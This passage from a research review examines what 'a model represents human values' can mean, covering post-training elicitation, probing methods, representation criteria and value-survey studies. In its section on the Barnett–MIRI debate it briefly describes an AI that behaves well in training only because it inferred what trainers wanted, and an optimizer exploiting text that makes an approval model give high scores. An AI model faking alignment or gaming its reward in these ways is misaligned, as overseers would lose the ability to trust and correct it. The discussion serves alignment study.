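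A model's score before adaptation also doesn't reliably show how easily it can improve. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, that both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, the best run reached 8.5% from one checkpoint and 55% from the other. They use "reachability" to mean what further training can attain within a fixed budget. This budget limits the training procedure, whereas task complexity limits only the length of the program.

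### Is adaptation superficial?

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". They fine-tuned models on growing numbers of examples and found that accuracy on maths, coding and multi-step questions rose as a power of the number of examples. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling.

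They also question how Zhou and colleagues measured success. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K maths benchmark, and the maths copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's only 0.24%. A preference for one model's answers can reflect their style far more than their correctness.

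Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the target score is part of their definition, so a task can take few bits at one score and many at a higher one. For Olmo3-32B, a program of 4,358 bits reached 72.2% accuracy on GSM8K, while one of about 1.2 million bits reached only 78.4%, and even longer programs hardly helped. The reply defends the revised hypothesis, but that hypothesis is weaker than the original. Zhou and colleagues' claim covered almost all of a model's capabilities, while the revised version requires only that many tasks have short programs with high scores. Without agreed limits for "short" and "high", it is hard to say what result would refute the revised version.

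*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin et al., 2025) defines superficial knowledge as what a pretrained model can gain by changing only its output layer, which turns the final activations into token probabilities. The researchers trained this layer in Llama 2 models to imitate the corresponding chat models. This removed all the toxic and unsafe responses in their tests, but recovered only 58% of the chat models' gain on GSM8K, a maths test, and 78% on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. In one maths problem, the altered model copied the chat model's step-by-step style but added the numbers wrongly.

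Changing only the output layer can still be a large change. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the layer has 131 million weights, or 2.1 billion bits at 16 bits each. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the method on Olmo3-7B and found that it gave neither short programs nor high accuracy. They also see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if a linear layer can extract it. Others had raised the same objection to linear probes.

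In the Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert rejects the hypothesis but accepts much of the idea behind it. He argues that post-training changes far more than style, since reinforcement learning can get a pretrained model to reason at length and do better on many tests. But he thinks it does this mainly by strengthening behaviour the model already had.

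Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, explain how this could produce large gains. A common form of reinforcement learning rewards good answers but penalizes moving far from the pretrained model's probabilities p₀. Its ideal result is

q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β)

where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a wrong answer starts out 1,000 times as likely as a right one, the right answer overtakes it once its reward is higher by more than β ln 1,000, or 6.9β. Accuracy can then rise suddenly, although the model could always produce the right answer occasionally. Li and Liu call this elicitation, and reserve "creation" for behaviour that the model could not practically produce before, given limits on sampling and search. A strict test of possibility would not work, because language models give almost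 every text some probability.

Some skills do seem to be missing after pretraining. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a model pretrained only on error-free maths solutions does not learn to correct errors, and fine-tuning can teach it to do so only if it lasts about as long as pretraining. This is compatible with the revised hypothesis, which covers many tasks but not all.

### What the measure leaves out

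Task complexity is uncomputable, so every measured program length is only an upper bound. Other experiments suggest that these bounds are loose. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by training only 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits, not counting the script. Supervised training of 13 numbers reached only 83%. However, the model was already instruction-tuned and may have seen similar problems in pretraining. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

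Counting 16 bits for each adapter weight also overstates how much information the weight holds. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters to memorize random tokens and found that they stored 2 to 3.4 bits per weight. An adapter on a random network stored about as much as one on a pretrained network when training could also adjust the scale of the network's output. An adapter's capacity to memorize therefore doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

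The complexity without a model, C(T_δ), is even harder to estimate, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues never calculate I(T_δ; θ), but their results do put an upper bound on it. Post-trained SmolLM3 solves 82.8% of GSM8K and takes about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits to store, so a program containing it could reach 72.2% without access to any other model. Olmo3-32B therefore contains at most about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits of information about GSM8K at that score. There is no useful lower bound. Programs that use random networks failed, which suggests that the task is complex, but a different kind of program might be much shorter.

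Task complexity also depends on the programming language. Python libraries don't count toward a program's length, so someone could cheat by hiding a solution in a library, though Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoid this. They prove that changing the machine that runs the programs changes task complexity by at most a constant that is the same for every task. But this constant could be larger than 4,358 bits, so comparisons between programs on the same machine are more meaningful than the totals.

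Task complexity also ignores running time, which can make a useful model appear to contain almost no information. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation, although it would never finish in practice. The complexity of chess is therefore low even without a model, and a trained chess network can reduce it very little.

Like description length, the measure omits the search for the program. To make training data for IFEval, Vergara-Browne and colleagues had a post-trained model write ten answers to each of 15,000 prompts, then kept the correct ones and removed duplicates. Even a short program can take a lot of work to find. Mao and colleagues trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint with random rewards on prompts that combined a maths instruction with random tokens. Its accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. A program could repeat that run by storing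 the training script, the instruction and a random seed, which might take only a few thousand bits. But finding the best seed required 32 training runs and a set of problems with known answers.

That last requirement applies to every program here, since none of them can be scored without a scoring function. Arithmetic has one, but for human values the scoring function is what researchers are trying to extract.

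## What "the model represents human values" can mean

The phrase "the model represents human values" leaves at least five details open: whose judgements it refers to, on which cases, who or what reads them from the model, how many resources the reading takes, and how accurate the result must be. A complete claim says that a specific reader, using no more than a specified amount of resources, can use the model to reproduce a specific group's judgements on specific cases to a specified accuracy.

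### One example with five changes

This example reuses the earlier stories about a doctor and a patient, in which the patient's request and the doctor's action are independent coin flips. A panel condemns doctors who go against the patient's wishes, but one verdict in twenty, at random, departs from this rule. One layer of a model encodes only the request and the action. The following claim is then true, because the probe can learn the rule and reach about 95%: "A small MLP probe, trained on 500 labelled stories, can predict the panel's verdicts on adult patients with at least 90% accuracy."

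Changing any one of the five details makes the claim false:

| Detail | Original | Changed to | Best accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose judgements | The panel's | Those of a second panel, which condemns doctors who did not explain the risks | 50% |
| Which cases | Adults | Small children, for whom the panel goes by the parents' wishes | 50% |
| Reader | MLP probe | Linear probe | 73% |
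| Cost | 500 labelled stories | 2 labelled stories | 73% |
| Accuracy required | 90% | 99% | 95% |

The first two changes assume that half the doctors explain the risks and half the parents want the treatment, independently of everything else. The layer records neither the explanation nor the parents' wishes, so a probe can do no better than chance. A linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations of request and treatment right. A probe with two labels leaves the verdict undetermined for at least two combinations.

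The model's weights and activations are the same in every row. Two researchers could therefore study this model, reach opposite conclusions about whether it "represents human values", and both report their results correctly.

### Relative to a reader

Philosophers of cognitive science use "representation" more strictly than machine learning researchers do. They reserve it for an internal state that helps explain how a system performs a task, but they disagree about what makes a state represent one thing rather than another.

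One view is that any claim that a model represents human values is relative to a reader. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives an argument for this view, although Harding's own account goes further. A single activation vector carries no mutual information about anything, because a quantity that never varies can't reduce uncertainty. The vector is informative only as one of the many the model might have computed, and only given some way of decoding them. Harding therefore defines the information in a vector h relative to a probe g, as the negative entropy of the probe's prediction, −H(g(h)). For a yes-or-no verdict, this is −0.47 bits if the probe assigns "wrong" a probability of 90%, and −1 bit, the minimum, if it assigns 50%. The measure depends on the probe's confidence, not its accuracy, so a confident mistake scores as high as an equally confident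 correct answer.

V-information and Aaronson's criterion both make the reader explicit. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, show why this matters. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates what the activations contain from what an oracle can put into words. An oracle may give the correct word a substantial probability, or produce a closely related word, without ever producing the correct one. Someone who relied on the oracle's answers would conclude that the concept was missing from the activations.

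The main objection is that, on this view, a model seems to acquire values when someone trains a better probe, although nothing inside it has changed. A defender can reply that a letter in an unknown language also becomes legible when someone learns the language. That is a good answer if we want to know what people can get out of a model, but it is less satisfying as an explanation of the model's behaviour. If a model refuses to help with a theft because it has registered who owns the goods, that was the reason before anyone built a probe for ownership.

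### Fixed by what the model uses

A rival view starts from this last point and holds that what a model represents depends on what the model does with the information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes an older tradition in which representation requires carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. This makes probes relevant, but carrying information can't be sufficient for representation, since even Flint's rock in orbit carries information about human affairs. On a strict reading, the requirement also rules out false representations, because smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one.

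Harding proposes three criteria that deal with both problems. They apply to a model performing a specified task, with a measure of how good its outputs are:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property. To test this, a researcher looks for a probe that predicts the property well on new inputs.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform the task. If the researcher reduces the information and leaves everything else alone, the output should get worse in the expected way.
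- Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about an input. If the researcher corrects them, the output should improve.

The words "in the expected way" exclude accidental damage. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". Erasing whether the subject is singular should move both towards 50%. If the model switches to "was" instead, its output has changed, but the experiment gives no evidence about singular and plural.

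The misrepresentation test is especially useful for values because it can separate factual mistakes from moral disagreements. Suppose a model condemns a woman for taking her own bicycle back from a thief. A researcher finds that a layer represents the bicycle as belonging to the thief, and corrects only that error. If the model now approves, the factual error caused the condemnation. If it still condemns her, it may be applying a different rule about taking things back. A probe for ownership would find the same error in both cases.

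Harding's account doesn't remove the reader, however. The later layers of the model decode the activations, but they don't do so in an explicit step that anyone can inspect. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for them. An intervention a reduces the information in h only if

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

for every successful probe g that is a plausible stand-in. It must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. Harding suggests admitting only linear probes and preferring smaller ones, but treats both limits as provisional and leaves the full list of stand-ins as an open problem. A researcher who admits different probes could reach a different verdict about the same model.

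The requirement to leave other properties unchanged is hard to meet when properties often occur together. If no intervention can change what a layer encodes about wrongness without also changing what it encodes about illegality, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of the two it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) raises the broader problem of what makes a state represent cats rather than cat-shaped things. In the case of values, a state might represent "wrong", "illegal", "what most people online condemn" or "what gets an angry reply", among other possibilities.

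Another objection is that Harding's criteria are tied to a task. On these criteria, a model might represent consent for answering exam questions but not for drafting hospital letters. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that building the task into the criteria makes claims about representation much less general, and therefore weaker as explanations. The paper also drops the misrepresentation criterion. Task-specific claims are indeed less general, but they may be safer for values, because a model that uses the concept of consent in one task gives us little guarantee that it will use it in another.

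### Criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when an internal state is enough like a belief to deserve the name. They give four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Requirement | What it demands | A version for moral verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true where we expect the model to know the answer | The verdicts are right in clear cases |
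| Coherence | The beliefs are consistent and survive rewording | "Ann wronged Ben" and "Ben was wronged by Ann" get the same verdict |
| Uniformity | The same decoding works across subjects | A probe trained on theft also works on medical consent |
| Use | The model relies on the state in producing its output | Changing the state changes the model's advice |

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no single requirement is enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but the statements contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone is too weak, because labeling statements by whether most Westerners believe them can be about as consistent as labeling them by whether they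 are true.

The uniformity requirement again depends on the reader. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement: if truth had a different code for every subject, nobody would know where to look for the model's belief about a new sentence. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence of this problem, as the direction encoding truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. With better methods, researchers might find a pattern in these differences, and a model that had failed the requirement would then pass. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this because they want a state that plays the role of belief inside the model and is also useful to the people interpreting it.

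### Able to state the judgements on request

The phrase can also mean that the model states the right judgements when asked, regardless of its internal states. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4 could largely do this, and that this was important news for AI alignment. He was addressing Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long warned that advanced AI might pursue the wrong goals. One of Yudkowsky's illustrations was a genie that is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building and throws her out of it.

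Barnett distinguished between an AI that merely understands human values, which might still lie or say nothing, and an explicit function that people can consult about any outcome. Barnett thought GPT-4 came close to providing this function because it answered ethical questions sensibly and generally did what people meant instead of what they literally said. The function had to match the judgement of an ordinary person, and Barnett expected models to meet that standard soon. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that alignment was now easy.

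Task complexity makes the argument more precise. The question "Is this outcome good or bad?" takes 224 bits as plain text. If a model answers it well, a very short program can extract a standard of value that nobody knows how to write down directly. The values may still be complex, but the complexity is in the model's weights.

Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to be good at predicting human judgements. He said the hard part is getting human values into the system's preferences, and that the complexity of those values matters because it leaves more to get right. Defenders of this position added that false beliefs cause errors in many subjects, so training tends to remove them, whereas an AI indifferent to human welfare could be as good at astrophysics as one that cares about it. A critic objected that developers can also train on moral examples and so penalize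 bad preferences directly. The answer was that an AI with an unrelated goal might still behave well in training because it had worked out what its trainers wanted.

Bensinger didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem. Others asked what it added, since people can already make human-level moral judgements. One participant pointed out that "Dial a random phone number and ask what's good" is also a short program, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Another replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a model can follow a decision and answer at every step.

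Soares doubted that GPT-4 could identify safe goals for a superintelligence, at least in a form that anyone could connect to one. When Barnett asked for a testable prediction, Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. Soares did not expect the models then in development to suggest anything like working out what people would want on reflection, although careful humans have come up with such ideas.

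Several participants also argued that a stated judgement is only a proxy for what people value. Human feedback had trained GPT-4 to give answers that people approve of, which can differ from answers that are right. As with other rewards, rare errors become common once a system optimizes for the model's approval. Suppose the model wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. Someone who asks about ten harmful plans will probably see no mistakes, but a system that searches through a million will find about 1,000 that the model approves. Daniel Kokotajlo gave the example of a system that finds text that makes the model give a high score to anything containing it. A system that optimizes only for high scores would start using the text, even if the result was obviously harmful.

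Barnett answered that many replies attacked the claim that MIRI expected AI not to understand human values, a claim he had explicitly rejected. His point was about specifying values in a form people can use, which MIRI had also described as difficult. He thought it inconsistent to demand better-than-human moral judgement now, when the old examples were about genies that lacked common sense. Bensinger disputed this reading of the examples. He said they illustrated a gap in theories of rational agency, because it is surprisingly hard to write down even a goal as simple as filling a bucket without inviting serious side effects.

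Barnett conceded that a human-level specification of values could have strange flaws that appear only when a system optimizes it to the extreme, and that making an AI pursue the specified values was a separate, unsolved problem. A year later he regretted some of his wording but kept his main claim, that developers now have an explicit and inexpensive standard to use in training.

Much of this dispute arises because the two sides fill in the open details differently. Barnett's claim is that a model can answer questions about how ordinary people would judge situations described in text, about as accurately as a human could. His critics were concerned with the unusual cases that a powerful optimizer would seek out, where even rare errors could be disastrous. Success on the situations in Barnett's claim is weak evidence of success on those cases. Whether a model cares about human values is a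 separate question about the model's own preferences. GPT-4 had also gone through post-training, so its answers don't show how easily anyone could have obtained the same judgements from the pretrained model.

### No agreed scoring function

Every version of the claim requires some measure of accuracy. Without an agreed scoring function for values, the choice of reference answers may determine which model scores best.

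Suppose 60% of the public think that a doctor was wrong to hide a diagnosis, while an ethics committee concludes after a day of discussion that the doctor was right. One model answers "wrong", a second answers "not wrong", and a third gives "wrong" a probability of 60%. The first does best if the answer key is the majority view, the second if it is the committee's conclusion, and the third if the aim is to predict how people are divided. Which model best represents human values therefore depends on what "human values" means. The same ambiguity arose in the debate over GPT-4, where one commenter thought that Barnett meant the values people report when asked and that MIRI meant what people would want after ideal reflection.

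Restricting the test to settled cases avoids the disagreement but leaves it unclear what a probe tracks. Herrmann and Levinstein note that researchers can test accuracy only on questions with known answers, which excludes statements such as "humans have free will" and much of philosophy. On the questions that remain, many other properties coincide with truth. Settled moral cases have the same problem. For example, nearly everyone condemns torturing a child for fun, but the act is also illegal, widely denounced and usually described in harsh language. A probe that tracks any of these properties would pass the test but could be wrong about the contested cases, where people most want help.

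A researcher can test whether verdicts are coherent without knowing which ones are correct, for example by checking that a verdict stays the same when the names in a story change. But a consistent racist code could also pass many such checks. Harding's misrepresentation test doesn't solve this problem, because correcting an activation requires knowing the true label. The test can be used for the question of who owned the bicycle, but not for whether taking it back was wrong if people disagree about that.

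### The knowledgeable reader

A language model used as a reader already contains a lot of information about morality, so its answers may come from that information even when they appear to be findings about another model.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. They gave a target model's activations to a reader model using two methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the reader's own computation without extra training, while LIT trains the reader to answer questions about the activations it receives. For comparison, the same kind of model answered from the original text alone. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and reader, LIT and the text-only model both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model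 did best, with 68% against 61% for LIT. High accuracy on these questions therefore doesn't show that the reader learned anything from the target beyond what was in the text.

They then trained target models on facts about invented people, whose names and tastes no other model could have learned. Both methods scored zero, although the targets had learned the facts. When the reader was also trained on such facts, Patchscopes averaged 35% over six questions and LIT 24%. When only the reader was trained on them, the averages were 37% and 27%, so the target's knowledge made no visible difference. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but a faithful reader should have done clearly better with the target that had learned the facts.

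The risk is greater with moral questions, because almost any capable language model can give a sensible verdict on a familiar story. The target's contribution is therefore the reader's accuracy with the target's activations minus its accuracy without them. If a reader agrees with a panel 92% of the time with the activations and 90% of the time with only the story, the activations contributed 2 percentage points.

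The choice of comparison matters. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, studied systems in which one model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. They gave a separate language model, the judge, only the description and asked it questions about the source text. They then repeated the questions with a description of a closely related text that had a different answer, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" in place of "Alice lent Bob a book". Within the first few hundred training updates, the judge typically came to give the correct answer 3 to 11 times as much probability with the matching description as with the other one. The descriptions therefore carried information about the particular text. Yet in four publicly released systems of this kind, the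 source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions.

For values, comparison with a mismatched description rules out a judge that ignores the description, but not one that makes the moral judgment itself. If a description says that Bob took Alice's book without asking, the judge can infer that Bob did wrong even if the target model doesn't represent wrongdoing. A mismatched description would change the judge's verdict, so the test would credit the target with moral knowledge when it had only preserved the events of the story. Comparing the judge with one that reads the original story would remove this credit.

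But a score of zero on that comparison doesn't show that the target lacks moral knowledge, because the reader gains nothing from the target if both have the same moral knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest finding cases where the two models give different answers and checking whether the target's activations move the reader towards the target's answer. To apply this to morality, researchers could train a target on the customs of an invented society where whistling after dark is a serious offence, then test whether a reader not trained on those customs can report the rule from the target's activations. This would show whether the reader can recover unfamiliar values from a model, but not how much of the reader's ordinary moral advice comes from the target, because the two models' knowledge of ordinary morality overlaps.

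## Reading value judgements with probes and questions

A linear probe contains no information about morality before training, unlike a language model used as a reader, but it can learn from its labels. Four measures help to interpret its accuracy: its score on a control task, its score on an untrained network, the description length of the labels, and how changing what the probe reads affects the model's behaviour. Most experiments on human values report only one or two of these.

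### A single direction for good and bad

Schramowski and colleagues (2022) looked for morality in sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that each summarize a whole sentence. They applied principal component analysis (PCA) to BERT's embeddings of short phrases about actions to find the direction along which the embeddings varied most. An action's position along this "moral direction" broadly agreed with people's views on whether one should do it.

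Later researchers applied the same idea to wellbeing, using ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgements. The task in its utilitarianism section is to choose the more pleasant of two events, such as buying a toothbrush with soft bristles or one whose bristles hurt your gums. The researchers put both events into one prompt, swapped their order in a second prompt, and subtracted one prompt's embedding from the other's. They computed the first principal component of these differences over about 14,000 training pairs and used a logistic model to turn each pair's position along it into a choice. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which represents each text as 1,536 numbers, this method was correct on 73.7% of test pairs. BERT-large, fine-tuned on all the labelled training pairs, reached 74.6%.

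PCA, like the methods in the next section, doesn't use labels. The logistic model does, but mainly to learn which end of the component is pleasant, which takes only 1 bit. A control task would add nothing, because a probe with a single weight can't memorize a list of answers.

But decoding requires more information than that bit. To find the component, the reader also needs thousands of pairs that differ mainly in pleasantness. If the pairs had differed mainly in length, the first component would probably have tracked length, so whoever wrote the pairs had already supplied part of the answer. The researchers also compared 14 embedding models, seven prompt templates and two ways of presenting the events, and finding the best combination takes labelled pairs too.

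One dimension also captures only a small part of the judgement. If the reader is equally confident about every pair, 73.7% accuracy corresponds to 0.17 usable bits out of 1. Accuracy levelled off only at 10 to 50 components. The near-tie with BERT-large compares two different models, so it doesn't show that one label can replace 14,000.

The researchers reported no results from an untrained model, which would have shown whether pleasantness stands out only after training. They also reported no causal test to show whether the direction affects anything the model does.

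### Moral words and moral context

Some sentences contain a word that reveals the verdict. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, measured how much such words help a probe on OLMo-2 1B, a purely pretrained model. In one set of 240 pairs, the two sentences differ by a single loaded word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". In another set of 200 pairs, the action stays the same and one or two milder words change. For example, a woman lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him.

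The second set contains four kinds of pair, which vary the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles. Reblitz-Richardson trained linear probes on three kinds and tested them on the fourth, which shares almost none of the changed words. The baseline was a classifier that sees only which words occur. The trained model in this table is a checkpoint from after 36,000 training steps:

| Test | Words only | Untrained model | Trained model |
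|---|---|---|---|
| One loaded word | 86% | 59% | 96% |
| Milder words, new kind of pair | 60% | 55% | 83% |

A word list explains most of the probe's success on the first test but little of its success on the second. Probes trained on the untrained model did poorly on both tests, so the probes did not simply learn the task from their labels.

The word baseline may be too weak for the second test. It treats every new word as unknown, whereas a pretrained model's word vectors place "humiliate" near "hurt". A probe could therefore transfer by detecting unpleasant words without using the rest of the sentence. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for some pairs. For example, giving bread to a hungry stranger is better than giving it to a wealthy one, although "hungry" is the less pleasant word. The Deep Value Benchmark separates values from surface features in a similar way. Conditional probing,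 with the context-free word vectors as the baseline, would measure how much the context adds.

Accuracy on the loaded words stopped improving after about 4,000 steps. Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise in the activations was needed to push accuracy below 60%. This tolerance changed throughout training, mostly because the scale of the activations changed, and it stayed almost flat after a correction for scale. Reblitz-Richardson did not measure description length, which could have shown whether later training let the probe learn from fewer pairs. The paper's causal test was exploratory and had no controls, and Reblitz-Richardson draws no conclusion from it.

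A high score can also mean less than it seems. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe on the same model for each category of moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Every probe reached 100% accuracy at its best layer, compared with an average of 51% before pretraining. But the test sets had at most 16 sentences, and a perfect score on 16 test sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. Probes for tense, topic, grammatical number and three other non-moral properties also reached 100%.

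The moral probes differed from the non-moral ones more in direction than in accuracy. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged 0.26 among the moral probes and 0.013 among the non-moral ones. The moral probes therefore share a component that the others lack, although it may reflect the emotional charge of moral sentences rather than morality itself.

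These probes only separate moral sentences from neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The dilemma probes averaged 94% at their best layers, but they only had to distinguish the dilemma from a neutral sentence, so their success doesn't show whether the model encodes a verdict on the nurse. A causal test could have shown whether the directions the probes found affect the model's verdicts.

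### From abstract values to stories and decisions

If a model represents a value in a general form, a probe trained on abstract descriptions of the value should also recognise it in concrete cases. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, tested this with ten values, including patriotism, equality, curiosity and rest, on six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They built the training data for each value in three steps:

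1. GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about the value and 400 unrelated ones.
2. A language model explained each sentence in up to 80 words.
3. GPT-4o scored every word of the explanations from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brought the value to mind.

The researchers then trained a linear probe for each value to predict the scores from the activations. They applied the probes to stories, including one that never mentions curiosity but describes children who find a hidden diary and spend hours deciphering it. In all six models, texts about a value scored higher on average with that value's probe than with the others, whether the texts were abstract descriptions, stories or the written reasoning behind decisions. The probes' scores on the stories also agreed closely with ratings by three newer language models.

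The main text reports no control task, although the experiment is unusually well suited to one because the labels belong to single words and many of these words recur in the test texts. A control task would show how much the probe can gain by memorizing words. This is a real risk because GPT-4o had to use the value's name in every relevant sentence. The probe also transfers to stories without the name, so it doesn't detect only the name, but it could still be detecting associated words such as "discovered". A classifier that sees only the text, like the one in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, would measure how well this shortcut works.

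Some evidence suggests that the probes do more than identify words. They did best in the middle layers, whereas a probe that only needed to identify words should do well in the early layers too. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) reports a similar pattern for probes of basic human values in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with low accuracy in the early layers.

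BACH-V's main text also doesn't report results for an untrained model or a description length. Comparing against an untrained model would show how much of the transfer depends on pretraining. A description length would show whether each probe could have learned from a few hundred scored words instead of the roughly 36,000 it had.

Zhang and colleagues tested causation by adding the direction of a value's probe to the activations. This made the models more likely to judge that an event involved the value and to choose the action that expressed it, but had no clear effect on judgements about abstract descriptions. The researchers suggest that abstract values act as "stable anchors". A simpler explanation is that the abstract descriptions were mostly clear-cut cases, on which judgements are hard to shift, whereas the researchers had excluded events and decisions on which a model was already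 nearly certain.

The probes recover patriotism as GPT-4o labelled it, which may differ from how any group of people would label it. They measure how strongly a text evokes patriotism, but not how much weight patriotism should have relative to rest or equality.

### Tests with human labels and written reasoning

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven pretrained models and the post-trained version of each, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of five moral foundations, they computed a direction by taking the model's average activation on about 200 short scenarios and subtracting its average on contrasting ones. A direction computed this way has much less freedom to fit its labels than a trained probe does. They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation.

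In the pretrained models, all 35 combinations of model and foundation separated the labelled posts from the others with an AUROC above 0.55, a threshold only slightly better than guessing. The researchers reported each combination at the layer with the greatest separation, and picking the best of dozens of layers can make a useless direction look slightly informative. The main text doesn't report the same selection for an untrained model or random directions, which would show how much of the weaker results comes from choosing the best layer.

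The causal evidence is stronger. Adding a foundation's direction to the activations raised a model's scores for that foundation on a moral questionnaire, and subtracting it lowered them. In 68 of 70 cases, the change was nearly proportional to the intervention's strength. This shows that the directions can influence moral answers, but not that the models rely on them when nobody intervenes.

Post-training changed the separation in different ways. It strengthened the care direction in Llama-3.1-8B but weakened all five directions in Qwen2.5-7B.

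Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, looked for ethical theories in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The models wrote four steps of reasoning about each moral case. For each step, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, divided 100 points among five theories, including Kantian duty, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The researchers trained linear probes to predict this division from the activations.

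Compared with a baseline that was given only the step number and predicted the average division of points for that step, the probes lowered the divergence from the labels by 22% for Llama and 17% for Qwen, or only about 0.05 and 0.04 bits per step. GPT-OSS-120B assigned the points from the written reasoning, so a capable reader of the same text could recover them without any activations. The paper's main text doesn't include a text-only baseline, which would show whether the activations make the theories any easier to read.

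The steering results were mixed. Before steering, both models were slightly more accurate when they kept to one theory than when they switched. Steering widened this gap from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen and removed it in Llama. These changes are uncertain because the researchers ran the steered models at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones. The probes worked best in different layers from those where an intervention had the largest estimated effect.

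### Three ways of asking

Asking a model about its values requires no labels, and some ways of asking require no access to the model's internals. But the result depends heavily on how researchers ask and how they score the reply. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, put 206 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey to models from several families. One question asks how important family is in your life. They compared three ways of obtaining an answer:

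- Token probabilities: compare how likely the model is to produce each option's letter next.
- Sequence perplexity: compare how well the model predicts each complete answer, such as "A. Very important".
- Text generation: let the model answer ten times and count its choices.

The researchers then varied details that shouldn't matter, such as the prompt template, the order of the options and whether their labels were letters or digits. All three methods often gave different answers after these changes. Sequence perplexity was the most stable, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. In some cases, more than half the answers changed depending on whether the researchers counted the token "A" with or without a leading space.

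A method that always gave every option the same probability would be stable but useless, so Shen and colleagues also tested whether the answers responded to relevant information. They asked the models to answer as someone from one of six countries and compared the results with that country's survey data. Agreement improved for nearly every model and method, although the generated text changed little for several models.

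The improvement may not reflect knowledge of the countries. The alignment score depends on how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn the model's answers into the survey's. Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose the four options, in order. A model that always chooses the first option scores 0.67, while one that gives all four the same probability scores 0.83 without using any information about people. Naming a country could therefore raise the score merely by making the model less certain. An untrained model would be a useful baseline, since its answers would probably be close to uniform. Asking about the wrong country would show whether the improvement depends on naming the right one.

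For the comparison with actions, GPT-4-turbo wrote everyday scenarios in which two actions express opposite values. In one, someone's spouse suggests moving their elderly parents into the couple's home, and the person either prepares a room or proposes a nearby care facility. The models rated each action separately. The correlation between these ratings and the models' survey answers was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, and some smaller models showed no correlation or a negative one. At a correlation of 0.3, the survey answers account for 9% of the variation in the ratings.

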